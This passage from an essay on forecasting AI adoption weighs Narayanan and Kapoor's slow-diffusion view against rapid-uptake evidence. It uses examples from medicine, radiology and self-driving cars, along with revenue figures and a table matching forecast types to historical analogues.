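Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further where mistakes could do serious harm. Their example is a tool that the health software company Epic built to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and produced many false alarms.

An earlier forecast about radiology supports their view. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI can now read many kinds of scan well, but Deena Mousa (2025) reports in *The algorithm will see you now* that American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Radiologists do much besides reading scans, and insurers and regulators have been reluctant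 to let AI work alone. There was a similar gap between good demonstrations of self-driving cars and their everyday use.

Those who compare AI with computing reply that people have adopted it unusually fast. One study found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, whereas only 20% had used a personal computer three years after the first mass-market one. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that computers were expensive while chatbots are often free, and that most people used AI only occasionally. The adoption study estimated that generative AI was used for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.

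Revenue is harder for them to dismiss, because customers don't usually pay for something they hardly use. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8 times in 2025, which surprised even optimistic forecasters. But at $30.4 billion, it is only about 0.03% of the world economy. Early growth from a small base is compatible with either view, and ChatGPT has existed for only four years, which is too short to test a claim about decades.

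A second reply is that AI may need less reorganisation than electricity did. An AI agent that can use ordinary software and follow written instructions could fit into an office much as a new employee does. That argument depends on models becoming reliable enough to work without constant checking. Epoch's tests suggest that they aren't yet that reliable, even in a small organisation that knows AI well and has strong reasons to use it.

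### Matching the comparison to the forecast

Much of the disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different things. Davidson writes mainly about AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about the rest of the economy. AI research could speed up greatly while hospitals take years to approve its results.

| Subject of the AI forecast | Closest comparison | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
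| Training computing power, or the price of a given ability | Transistors and DNA sequencing | Missing a change in the speed of the trend |
| Score on a benchmark | Computing, but with a ceiling | Too cautious, as in most tests since 2021 |
| Doing a whole job without supervision | Self-driving cars | Too early, because rare problems take longest to solve |
| Making decisions that the law reserves for professionals | Medicine | Too early if the forecaster overlooks the approval process |
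| Share of people or companies using AI | Earlier technologies' S-curves | In either direction, because nobody knows where growth will level off |
| New cures found with AI | Drug development | Too early, because trials still take years |
| Machines that can do everything people can | Fusion | In either direction, with no agreed measure of progress |

The comparison with self-driving cars is weakest for jobs in which mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. Someone can discard a bad chart made by AI, whereas a self-driving taxi has to handle every junction safely. For jobs like making charts, a forecaster might reasonably start from the trend in AI's abilities and add a short delay. For dangerous jobs, it makes more sense to start from how long people took to trust earlier machines that did dangerous work.

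The comparison with fusion is also imperfect, because AI already does much useful work, while no fusion plant sells electricity. Still, both have a distant goal and no agreed scale for measuring progress towards it. Forecasters can say when a model will probably reach 90% on a particular test, but no curve shows how many such tests separate today's models from a machine that can do every human job.
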